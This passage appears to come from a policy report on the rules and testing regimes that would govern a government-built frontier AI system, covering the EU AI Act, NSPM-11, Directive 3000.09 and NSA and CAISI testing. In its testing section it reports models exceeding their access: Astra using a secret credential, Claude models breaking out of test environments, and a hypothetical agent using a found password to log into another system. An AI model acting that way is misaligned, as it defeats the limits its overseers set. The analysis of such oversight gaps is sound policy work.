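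A financial crash could also lead to state control. Horowitz reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI computing, has about $50 billion in debt and that some of its bonds yield close to 18 percent. If a large AI developer or its main cloud supplier failed, the US government might rescue it, as it rescued General Motors, to keep its chips and researchers under American control. Officials who specialize in bankruptcy would then manage the government's large stake in an AI company, even though the government had not decided to run an AI program.

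## Which written rules would bind a government-built system?

Most of the laws that bind AI companies do not bind a government that builds its own AI. Some exempt defense and national security outright, and others apply only to businesses or to services that the public can use. A government program would still have rules to follow, but in the United States the executive branch writes most of them for itself. A president can cancel those rules with one sentence, as Donald Trump did in June 2026.

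Almost none of the commercial rules would bind a state laboratory. More of them would bind a company that trains one model for the public and another for the army, because its commercial business keeps it under the ordinary law.

### The European exemption

The EU AI Act has the plainest scope clause. Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. A private contractor therefore gets the same exemption as a defense ministry. The article also does not affect member states' powers over national security.

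The AI Act exempts only systems used "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out that a system must therefore comply with the Act if police forces use it too. A supplier that sells to both police and national security agencies has to build either two versions or one that complies. Vogiatzoglou doubts that a separate national security version would be profitable. That may be true for a small supplier, but Anthropic already makes Claude Gov for classified work, and a large defense budget can pay for a separate version.

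The exclusion also refers to AI systems, whereas the Act's duties on systemic risk apply to general-purpose models. If a company sells a model across Europe and a defense ministry builds a targeting system on it, the targeting system falls outside the Act, but the company must still evaluate the model it sells to everyone else. Neither the Act's rules for AI systems nor its duties on models would apply to a model that a ministry trained for its own forces and never put on the market.

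The EU AI Act is less clear about models that a company uses only in-house. The European Commission states that the Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before a release. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings under which the Act would nonetheless cover internal use, and tests them against the research exemptions. The answer could matter for a state-directed consortium that used its best model for civilian research inside the lab that trained it, but it would not matter for a purely military project, which Article 2(3) exempts anyway.

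The EU's Court of Justice could narrow the military exemption. In a 2020 ruling on data retention, *La Quadrature du Net*, it held that the national-security exception in EU law covers only what governments do themselves, so EU law applies when a state places obligations on private firms. Article 2(3) does not make that distinction, and Vogiatzoglou argues that it therefore conflicts with the case law. If the court agreed with her, a company working under a government order might lose the exemption, though a state laboratory would keep it. She also notes that EU data-protection law still applies when a security agency uses personal data that private firms collected. That law protects the people whose data is used, but it does not require anyone to check whether a model can help build a weapon.

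The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Like the AI Act, the treaty excludes defence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Countries may also leave out activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect human rights law and democratic institutions. The treaty's explanatory report refers to the European Convention on Human Rights, which, as Verfassungsblog notes, does not exclude national security from its scope. European governments would therefore remain liable if a secret AI system violated someone's rights, but that liability has little to do with how they test or release the system.

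### American state laws and federal immunity

The American state laws are written for companies, and no comparable military exemption is central to them. California's SB 53 applies to a "person" who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The $500 million revenue threshold for its heavier duties makes sense for OpenAI but fits badly with a department funded by Congress. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was more explicit. It defined a person with a list of private bodies that ended with "any other nongovernmental organization". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate large private developers.

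Even a better-drafted state law could not bind the Pentagon, because under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, which goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), states cannot regulate the federal government directly unless Congress clearly allows it. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine strictly in *Hancock v. Train* (1976). Congress had told federal facilities to meet air-quality standards, but the court held that Kentucky still could not make Army bases and other federal sites obtain state pollution permits. Congress amended the Clean Air Act the next year to let states require those permits. It could open federal AI programs to state law in the same way, though an administration that wants fewer state AI rules would be unlikely to support that.

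Contractors are a harder case, and they matter because they run most of the national laboratories. A private company, Lawrence Livermore National Security, runs the Livermore weapons laboratory in California. If it trained a frontier model for the Energy Department, it would clearly be a "person" under SB 53. The laboratory's budget is far above $500 million a year, although lawyers could dispute whether costs the government reimburses count as revenue. A contractor also runs Argonne, the site of the planned Solstice supercomputer, so the same argument could arise under Illinois law.

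States can generally apply their ordinary laws to federal contractors, but they cannot single contractors out or use them to control a federal operation. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for contractors' employees at the Hanford nuclear site, but not other workers, to claim compensation. The same year, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against that state's ban on private detention centers because the ban would have interfered with federal immigration detention.

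On those precedents, California could probably require Livermore's contractor to publish a safety framework, because the requirement would not stop the Energy Department from training or using anything. It could not make the contractor publish test results for a classified model, because federal secrecy law would override state law. SB 53 itself lets developers redact what they publish to protect national security. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so an agency could release its contractor from particular duties by writing conflicting terms into the contract.

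If OpenAI, which also sells to the public, trained a secret model for the Pentagon, SB 53 would still apply to the company, its published framework and its commercial models. The secret model might be the only part of its work that the public heard nothing about.

### Britain and China

Britain has no general AI statute, so a military program there doesn't need an exemption. The Ministry of Defence has its own rules in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, the main directive of which was published in November 2024. A Joint Service Publication is an internal instruction that the ministry's staff must follow. JSP 936 requires teams to assess an AI system's ethical risks throughout its life, and it requires each major part of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for AI.

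JSP 936 is closer to a company's safety framework than anything the Pentagon has published for AI in general. But the ministry both writes the rules and applies them to itself. The directive also suits systems with a known military purpose better than a general model whose abilities its makers discover only after training. It contains nothing like OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber capability, which lets staff know in advance what finding should change their plans.

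China's main rules for generative AI date from August 2023 and cover services offered to the public on the mainland. They do not apply to companies, research institutes and other organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A model that the People's Liberation Army trained for its own use would therefore fall outside the rules, and so would a company's in-house model, whether or not it had a military purpose.

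China's military rules are mostly secret. The Data Security Law of 2021 leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and publishes few of its regulations. In a position paper for the United Nations that year, the Chinese government said that military AI should remain under human control, but it did not describe how the army checks this. The army may have strict internal rules that a forecaster cannot confirm, so the lack of published rules does not prove that there are none.

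### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

American law treats national security systems separately from other federal computer systems. The category covers systems that are used for intelligence, military command or weapons, or that handle classified information. A 2025 budget-office memorandum known as M-25-21 sets the government's rules for civilian agencies' use of AI, but it does not apply to national security systems. Presidents have issued their own memoranda to cover those.

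President Biden signed NSM-25 in October 2024, along with a framework for how national security agencies could use AI. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework prohibited some uses, identified high-impact uses that needed additional scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing their risks. Agencies could not, for example, remove humans from the decisions needed to carry out a presidential order to use nuclear weapons. For high-impact uses, they had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, and keep an inventory.

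These were definite obligations, but an agency's own chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice in a particular case, for instance if following it would seriously impede important operations. The framework also mostly covered how AI was used. It would have restricted what the military did with a powerful model, but it did not require the military to publish danger thresholds before training one or to release anything like a system card afterward.

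On 5 June 2026, Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which included the framework. The new memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), has four "pillars". Under adoption, agencies must get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Under adaptation, they should use commercial or open-source AI where they can. Assurance covers whether the systems work and who can interfere with them, and accountability covers who is responsible for how they are used.

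The memorandum's adaptation pillar applies most directly to government-built systems. Agencies may "develop AI technologies internally" when a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons, and the memorandum requires no special approval or review for that choice. It also orders a plan for high-security computing facilities and a test range for national-security AI. These would help agencies that buy models, and an agency would need them to train its own.

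The assurance standard appears to cover internally built systems as well as purchased ones. It requires both to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable and robust system performs as required, including outside its intended conditions. A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behavior toward given objectives, and controllable if they can monitor it and correct it when needed.

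A company's safety framework also covers what a model is capable of doing, even if it reliably follows orders. Suppose an agency built a model that could plan and carry out novel cyberattacks on well-defended targets, did so dependably and stopped whenever an officer told it to. It would satisfy all four parts of the standard. At OpenAI, the same model would cross the Critical threshold and trigger extra safeguards even before release. For a military cyber unit, that ability might be the reason for building the model. Steerability and controllability address the loss of control over an AI system, which is only part of what companies now test for. That danger is still serious, and OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show why a military would care about it.

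Accountability runs through the chain of command, from voters to the president and down to commanders and operators. Agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible at every level. Military discipline gives these rules more force than a company's internal policy usually has, since an officer who breaks a lawful order can face a court-martial, but it works only if superiors want to enforce the rules. NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court, and its one explicit penalty, the loss of contracts, applies to companies. California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but nobody outside the executive branch has that power over an agency that ignores the memorandum.

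### The autonomous-weapons directive

The most detailed published rule for American military AI is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012, before either memorandum. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time that the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human input. Its stated aim was to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. It listed software errors, enemy hacking and confusion between people and machines among the possible causes of such failures.

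The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the revision created a working group to support reviews by senior officials, which are the directive's main safeguard. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* reports that these reviews take place before the military develops or fields an autonomous weapon, unless the weapon is exempt. Top officials for policy and technology and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve development, and a similar group must approve fielding. The exemptions include some defensive weapons that people supervise, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

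These reviews are closer to a company's deployment decision than anything in NSPM-11, and they are stricter in one respect, because officials must approve a weapon before its development as well as before its use. But the directive rules out very little. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters when the revision was released that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Lawfare judged that the revision differed little in substance from the 2012 version.

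The central requirement is also vague. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes has lacked a clear definition. Pentagon officials sometimes make the rule sound stricter than it is. One told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's process for approving weapons that choose and attack targets without further human involvement.

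For a frontier AI program, the larger problem is the directive's scope. It covers weapon systems but explicitly excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapons. A general-purpose model at a government laboratory would not need a senior review merely for being very capable, even if, like Astra, it could break into well-defended computer systems on its own. The review would begin only when somebody put the model into a drone or another weapon.

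### What came of the deadlines

NSPM-11 set a 90-day deadline of 3 September 2026 for three documents that would turn its principles into working rules. The Pentagon had to revise Directive 3000.09. The White House budget director and the interagency Committee on National Security Systems had to write a policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. The government also had to issue a classified annex.

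None of the three appears to be public as of early December. The annex's contents would be secret even if officials finished it on time. It may cover accidents, since the memorandum defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again in its public text.

The lack of public information about a new version is more informative for the weapons directive, because the Pentagon published both earlier versions and officials would gain from publicizing a new one. The new version is therefore more likely late than secret. Disagreement over definitions may have contributed to any delay. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes wide disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon and argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. The 2023 directive presumably remains in force until a new version takes effect.

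The policy for national security systems may have been delayed for a more mundane reason. In the same month that he signed NSPM-11, Trump ordered the re-establishment of the committee that was supposed to help write the policy, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs*. Agencies may also have the policy and already be following it. That would be better than having no rules, but outsiders couldn't check them, so they would be a weak basis for a forecast.

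The Pentagon did publish a more modest set of AI rules that month. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September and covers code written with AI. Developers must treat such code as unverified and remain fully accountable for it. A person must approve AI-made changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions, and teams must record which models and major datasets they used. A Pentagon laboratory that used AI agents to write its training software would have to take these rules into account. The rules are specific and fairly strict, so the department can write precise rules for AI, at least on a subject its software engineers already understand.

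### Fewer guardrails, or the same ones?

EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns for stronger regulation of government AI, thinks NSPM-11 removed real protections. It says the memorandum mentions constitutional rights without telling agencies how to respect them, and does not replace NSM-25's prohibited uses, high-impact uses and minimum practices. It also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of American citizens, although privacy and constitutional protections also cover many noncitizens in the United States.

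The administration gives nearly the opposite account in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. It calls NSM-25 outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the military dependent on single vendors. It presents civil liberties as non-negotiable and accountability as central to the new policy.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, includes separate essays by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Both are more favorable than EPIC, though neither simply accepts the White House's version. Horowitz, who had since left the Pentagon, finds "more continuity than change" once he sets the rhetoric aside. He notes that both administrations held people responsible for how the military uses AI, that experts from both parties had long recommended this,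 and that the Pentagon already expected to revise its weapons directive. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sees a change in who does the checking. Biden's approach sent voluntary tests of frontier models through a civilian standards body, while Trump's brings testing inside the national security agencies.

Horowitz and EPIC are mostly comparing different things. Horowitz is right that the policy's principles survived, though he helped shape that policy. EPIC is right that specific prohibitions and procedures disappeared. That loss matters more for what would bind an agency that built its own model, because it is much easier to show that an official engaged in a prohibited use than that someone failed to be accountable.

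The unpublished governance policy could still settle much of this disagreement. NSPM-11 requires it to be consistent with M-25-21, the civilian rules, "to the extent appropriate." Those rules have their own category of high-impact AI and require testing before use, impact assessments and continued monitoring. The policy would restore much of what EPIC says has been lost if it followed them closely, but not if it relied heavily on the qualifier. Horowitz questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a responsible-AI policy, and he wants Congress to keep watching. His argument for continuity is therefore weaker as a prediction than as a reading of the text.

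### What Congress has added

Rules in a statute would last longer than executive policies, since a president cannot rescind them alone. Congress usually writes its rules for military AI into the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defense policy. So far it has mostly required reports and new committees. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defense committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The fiscal 2025 act added regular reports on which autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. The defense committees may therefore learn of a change to the directive before the public does.

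The fiscal 2026 act deals more directly with advanced AI. It requires the Pentagon to form a team to develop a common way of assessing the department's AI models, and a steering committee to study more advanced systems, including AGI. These bodies could eventually produce something like a safety framework, but Congress did not define a level of capability at which the department would have to stop or add safeguards, and it left assessment to the same department that wants to use the models.

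A draft of the fiscal 2027 act would go much further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished it on 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the existing weapons review into law and explain what human judgment requires in practice. Operators would need a way to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would have to record how it selected targets and keep manual control available if something failed. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

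The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and omits a proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in several competing bills. Still, most of its language comes from a bill by two senior Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted that language into the main text, so the human-judgment rules have support in both parties.

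They are not yet law. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the act, and that disputes over total spending and Iran stood in the way. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes work on a joint House and Senate version. If this year's act leaves the provisions out, the new Democratic majorities could revive them next year. Some version seems somewhat more likely than not to become law by the end of 2027. It would apply more clearly to weapons and other military AI than to a general model still inside a laboratory.

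The Pentagon is moving faster on the organization that will use autonomous systems than on the rules for them. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a schedule under which the Pentagon will propose a commander by 7 January and the command will begin work by October 2027. The officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

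They have some legal basis for that confidence. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create a command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need a new statute. The Senate committee's draft would create a similar command and give it authority over its own operational testing. If both plans went ahead, Congress would have strengthened the rules for autonomous weapons while making one organization responsible for both fielding and testing them.

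### Which commercial duties have a government counterpart

The table compares the main duties that companies now have, by law or by their own policy, with the nearest rule for a US government program. It covers only rules in force or formally ordered, so it leaves out the Senate draft. The military also has duties that no AI company has, such as reviewing whether a new weapon complies with the laws of war.

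| Commercial duty | Nearest rule for a US government program | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Keep model weights secure | Rules for classified systems; a common AI security baseline ordered by NSPM-11 | Yes, and probably stricter |
| Check that a system works as intended | Reliability and control standards in NSPM-11; senior review of autonomous weapons | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | NSPM-11 and Directive 3000.09, both public but without thresholds for dangerous abilities | Weaker |
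| Evaluate severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Model-assessment team required by the fiscal 2026 defense act, with no fixed threshold | Weaker |
| Report serious incidents to an outside authority | General duties to inform congressional committees; no published AI-specific rule | Weaker |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Protected complaints to inspectors general and Congress, but not public disclosure of classified facts | Weaker |
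| Publish test results when releasing a model | None | None |
| Face a penalty from an outside enforcer for breaking the rules | None; discipline stays within the chain of command | None |
| Obey an outside regulator's order to restrict or withdraw a model, as in the EU | None | None |

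## Who would test a classified system, and for what?

A government program would almost certainly test its model, even if no law required it. Armed forces tested their equipment long before AI companies existed, because an unreliable weapon can kill the people who use it. But military testing mostly establishes whether a system does its job, while AI companies also check before launch for harm the model could do. A classified program could adopt either approach or both, and much would depend on who did the testing.

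### Mission tests and danger tests

In defense, TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Testing produces data on how a system behaves, and evaluation compares that data with a standard. Verification checks that engineers built what the specification describes. Validation checks that the result is useful to the people who will operate it.

The process starts with a mission. Suppose a navy wants software that picks out submarines in sonar recordings. Officials write requirements, such as the share of submarines the software must find and how many false alarms a crew can tolerate. Engineers check the software against these requirements while they develop it. Ordinary sailors then try it at sea, with noise, broken equipment and an opponent trying to hide. The testers report whether the software works and whether a crew can keep it running, and officials decide whether to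 buy it.

A dangerous-capability evaluation at an AI company starts with a threat, such as an untrained person who wants to make a pathogen. Staff work out which steps would stop that person today, write tasks that stand in for those steps, and choose the score at which the model would need more safeguards. They then try to get the model's best performance, a stage called elicitation, by giving it tools and repeated attempts and often by using a version that rarely refuses. Separate tests cover what the model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful, including whether it deceives its overseers or acts without permission.

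It is harder to prove that a model is safe than that sonar software works, because sailors can see the software find submarines. A model passes a bioweapons evaluation when skilled people try to get dangerous help from it and fail, which may only mean that they did not try hard enough. OpenAI allowed for this by counting Astra's refusals as correct answers.

Mission testing also assumes that a system behaves the same way on the test range as in the field. That is reasonable for a radar, which cannot recognize a test, but much less so for a model like Astra. During Apollo Research's work, Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that it was being tested.

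Defense testers do look for harm, though. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, program staff must list the hazards a system creates and rate how severe and how likely each one is, and an official must accept whatever risk remains. The military could add bioweapons or deception to the hazard list. But this method works best when engineers understand a machine's parts and can work out how they might fail. Engineers rarely understand a general-purpose model that well, so any list they wrote before training it would be incomplete.

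A military builder would probably test thoroughly for dangers related to its mission. A cyber unit that wants a model for hacking has strong reason to measure how well the model hacks, and could perhaps do so better than OpenAI. It has much less reason to check whether the model could help one of its own staff make a nerve agent.

### When an agent exceeds its authority

Much depends on how testers apply the four properties in NSPM-11's assurance standard. In a hypothetical case, an army office builds an agent to plan the supply of spare parts for a brigade's vehicles. The agent must identify which parts will run out within 30 days, with 95 percent accuracy and in under two hours. It has permission to read one database.

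During a test, that database is out of date. The agent searches the network, finds an administrator's password in an old script, and uses it to log in to another unit's maintenance system. It copies the current figures and delivers an accurate plan in 40 minutes.

| Property, as NSPM-11 defines it | Result if testers check only the plan | Check that would reveal the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | Pass | Treat staying within granted access as a requirement |
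| Robustness: keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Pass, despite bad data | Examine how the agent got around the bad data |
| Steerability: people can shape the system's internal behavior toward given objectives | Pass, since it pursued its objective | See whether it obeys limits that make the objective harder to reach |
| Controllability: people can monitor the system and correct it | Pass, if it stops on command | See whether monitors notice the login in time to act |

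Robustness is the most worrying of these properties. A test that rewards an agent for completing its task under bad conditions also rewards it for ignoring its permissions, unless the testers penalize that, which the memorandum's definitions do not prevent. A careful program office would forbid the agent to use passwords it had not been given, but that rule would cover only a kind of overreach someone had anticipated.

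Civilian testers have a similar problem. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who researches how AI agents are evaluated, says older methods checked only whether an agent had booked the right flight, so it could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. He says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act.

AI companies do at least look for this behavior. In its own tests, OpenAI found that Astra had used a secret credential to read Slack messages, which closely resembles it. But these checks have not been enough to prevent incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar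 incidents.

The army might also catch the agent because military security staff watch for access to secrets that users aren't cleared to see, and the second system could hold secrets that the agent's users aren't cleared for. A company's evaluators would not know whether the plan would keep the brigade moving, or whether the agent would still work after an enemy jammed its connection. A government program would need both sets of skills, which few organizations combine.

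### The civilian testing center

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, is the closest the US government has to an evaluator that follows commercial practice. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI before adding Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that companies supply versions with weaker safeguards and that the new agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI could therefore probably test a secret government model if asked.

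But AP puts its budget at only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that the center has far fewer technical staff and much less computing power than the companies whose models it tests. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in since.

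The center has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and some of its staff now report informally to the White House. But it still works with outsiders on test methods. In October, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, published DualChem, a benchmark it made through a partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the aim as helping agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. A government laboratory could use a test like this without revealing anything about its own model.

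CAISI's main weakness here is that it has no general power to make the Pentagon or an intelligence agency hand over a model. Its agreements are with companies. It is also small, and would struggle to insist if a much larger department refused.

### The classified review and the NSA

The administration gave the leading role in classified testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11. The order requires a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

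Developers can volunteer to have the government make that decision while a model is still in development. If the model qualifies, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order explicitly does not authorize licensing or mandatory approval, and it relies on existing funds. The benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities, so a model with dangerous biological knowledge could fall below the threshold.

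Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not release it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft and that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not classified, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders can argue that OpenAI set its definition of a Critical cyber model too high or applied it badly, because that definition is public, but they cannot do the same with the NSA's definition.

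The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ways a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models. Developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The report also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create a target for spies. Companies may feel less free to decline than the report suggests, since the administration separately made Anthropic suspend access to a powerful model in 2026.

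The order does not require agencies to submit their own models. If the Pentagon built one and submitted it, the director of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, would apply a secret threshold to it.

The NSA also wants to use the models it tests. In an August speech, its deputy director said he wanted "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. He linked the agency's talks with developers both to the new testing scheme and to getting better AI for its own work. He did not say whether the scheme was running or whether any company had shared an unreleased model. The White House has excluded models with publicly available weights from the scheme.

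An agency that hacks foreign networks, such as the NSA, is well qualified to judge whether a model can hack, but it also has a reason to want one that can. Its testers might measure a model's abilities accurately and still recommend fewer limits on its use than a civilian agency would, so their measurements would deserve more trust than their recommendations.

Even the NSA has had unreliable access to commercial models. In May, the White House chief of staff authorized it to keep using Anthropic's models although the Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain risk. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency had lost access to a newer model by late June. A state laboratory would not have this problem, because its testers would not depend on a vendor.

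In September, the Washington Sun reported, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA spends billions of dollars on testing AI. The agency's budget is secret, so outsiders cannot confirm this. The nearest figure comes from *白宮祕撥90億 為情報機構AI加把勁*, the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal's summary of New York Times reporting from May. The White House had approved a $9 billion request to buy advanced chips for the intelligence agencies, but Congress still had to approve it. The White House was also redirecting another $800 million to get computing power sooner.

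The NSA and CIA would share those chips and use them both to run AI tools and to test them. The NSA may well spend billions on computing that it uses partly for testing, but it seems unlikely to spend billions on testing alone. Even a small share of that money, though, would exceed CAISI's whole budget. The same officials worried that a shortage of chips would delay testing of AI for top-secret work, so the NSA's advantage in computing power may be smaller than the request suggests.

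### The Pentagon's independent test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The director reports directly to the defense secretary, with no one else reviewing or approving the reports first, and also reports to Congress each year. For major weapons, the law bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the operational test, except in roles they would also have once the weapon was in service. The Pentagon cannot put such a weapon into full production until the director has reported whether it works in combat conditions.

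No AI company has given its evaluators a position this strong. But in May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to stop using support contractors. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office had issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems five months earlier. The law protected what the director could report, but it did not guarantee the office enough staff to find problems.

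The office's powers also fit AI poorly. Full production is a natural checkpoint for a missile, since each copy costs money and takes time to build. A model's weights can be copied in minutes, so a model could spread across a department without reaching that checkpoint. Congress also created a separate purchasing route for software in the fiscal 2020 defense act, and programs on that route do not count as major defense programs unless senior officials decide otherwise. The office has no authority over the Energy Department, whose laboratories are the most likely home for a civilian state program.

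Some agencies are building their own testing capacity. The National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, has assembled a set of graphics processors called the Ultra Dense Environment to test the models it uses for tasks such as pointing satellites, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*. An agency should test the models it relies on, but this is testing by the user for its own purposes, which TEVV already serves well.

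NSPM-11 required the defense secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard TEVV methods by 3 October. A plan for computing facilities, due a month earlier, was supposed to include an AI test range for national-security uses, if Congress funds it. Neither the methods nor the range seems to have appeared in public by early December. The methods may exist in classified form, because the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate".

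The content of those methods matters more than their date. If they cover only the four properties in the memorandum, they will improve mission testing but leave other programs to test for most dangerous capabilities. Nothing in the memorandum forbids adding tests for biological uplift, deception and acting outside authorized scope, and the NSA's experience with its cyber benchmarks makes such tests a little more likely.

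### What secrecy adds and what it costs

Government experts can test for dangers that nobody else can test for properly. Much of what scientists know about nuclear weapons is classified, so most people at an AI company cannot write a realistic question about them or tell whether a model's answer is right. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude for nuclear risks in 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. It was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests.

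The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could use without seeing the classified weapons data behind them, and Anthropic knew how people talk to its models. Intelligence agencies could contribute to other tests in a similar way. They may know which step is holding back a particular terrorist group or foreign weapons program, so their testers could focus on whether a model helps with that step.

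Secret tests are also harder to cheat on. A classified benchmark is unlikely to end up in a model's training data, so a model could not pass it by recalling something published, which is how Astra got through one ExploitBench task. But a tester can get most of that benefit just by keeping the questions private. In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent institute, launched a platform that grades models on data it does not share (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

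The main drawback of classification is that fewer people can find mistakes. A government laboratory could misconfigure a test, as OpenAI did with Astra's health scores, and only cleared staff with a reason to see the results could notice. Outside researchers could not repeat the test with another method or point out that the testers had given up too early. This matters most for elicitation, where a new group with a new idea can get a model to do something earlier testers thought it could not.

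Clearance rules would also exclude many of the people best at this work, including independent researchers, most foreign researchers, and firms such as Apollo Research, which is based in London. Britain's AI Security Institute might be an exception, since the two governments already share intelligence.

In testing for nuclear weapons risks, the gain from secret knowledge easily outweighs the loss of outside testers, who lack the necessary facts. It probably doesn't in testing for deception and overreach by AI agents, because much of that expertise is in companies, universities and small nonprofits, and little of it depends on classified facts. A sensible government program would keep its weapons tests secret and let outsiders study the model's behavior on harmless tasks. However, a program that feared spies would find it hard to give outsiders the access they need.

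### Can a builder's own side judge the model?

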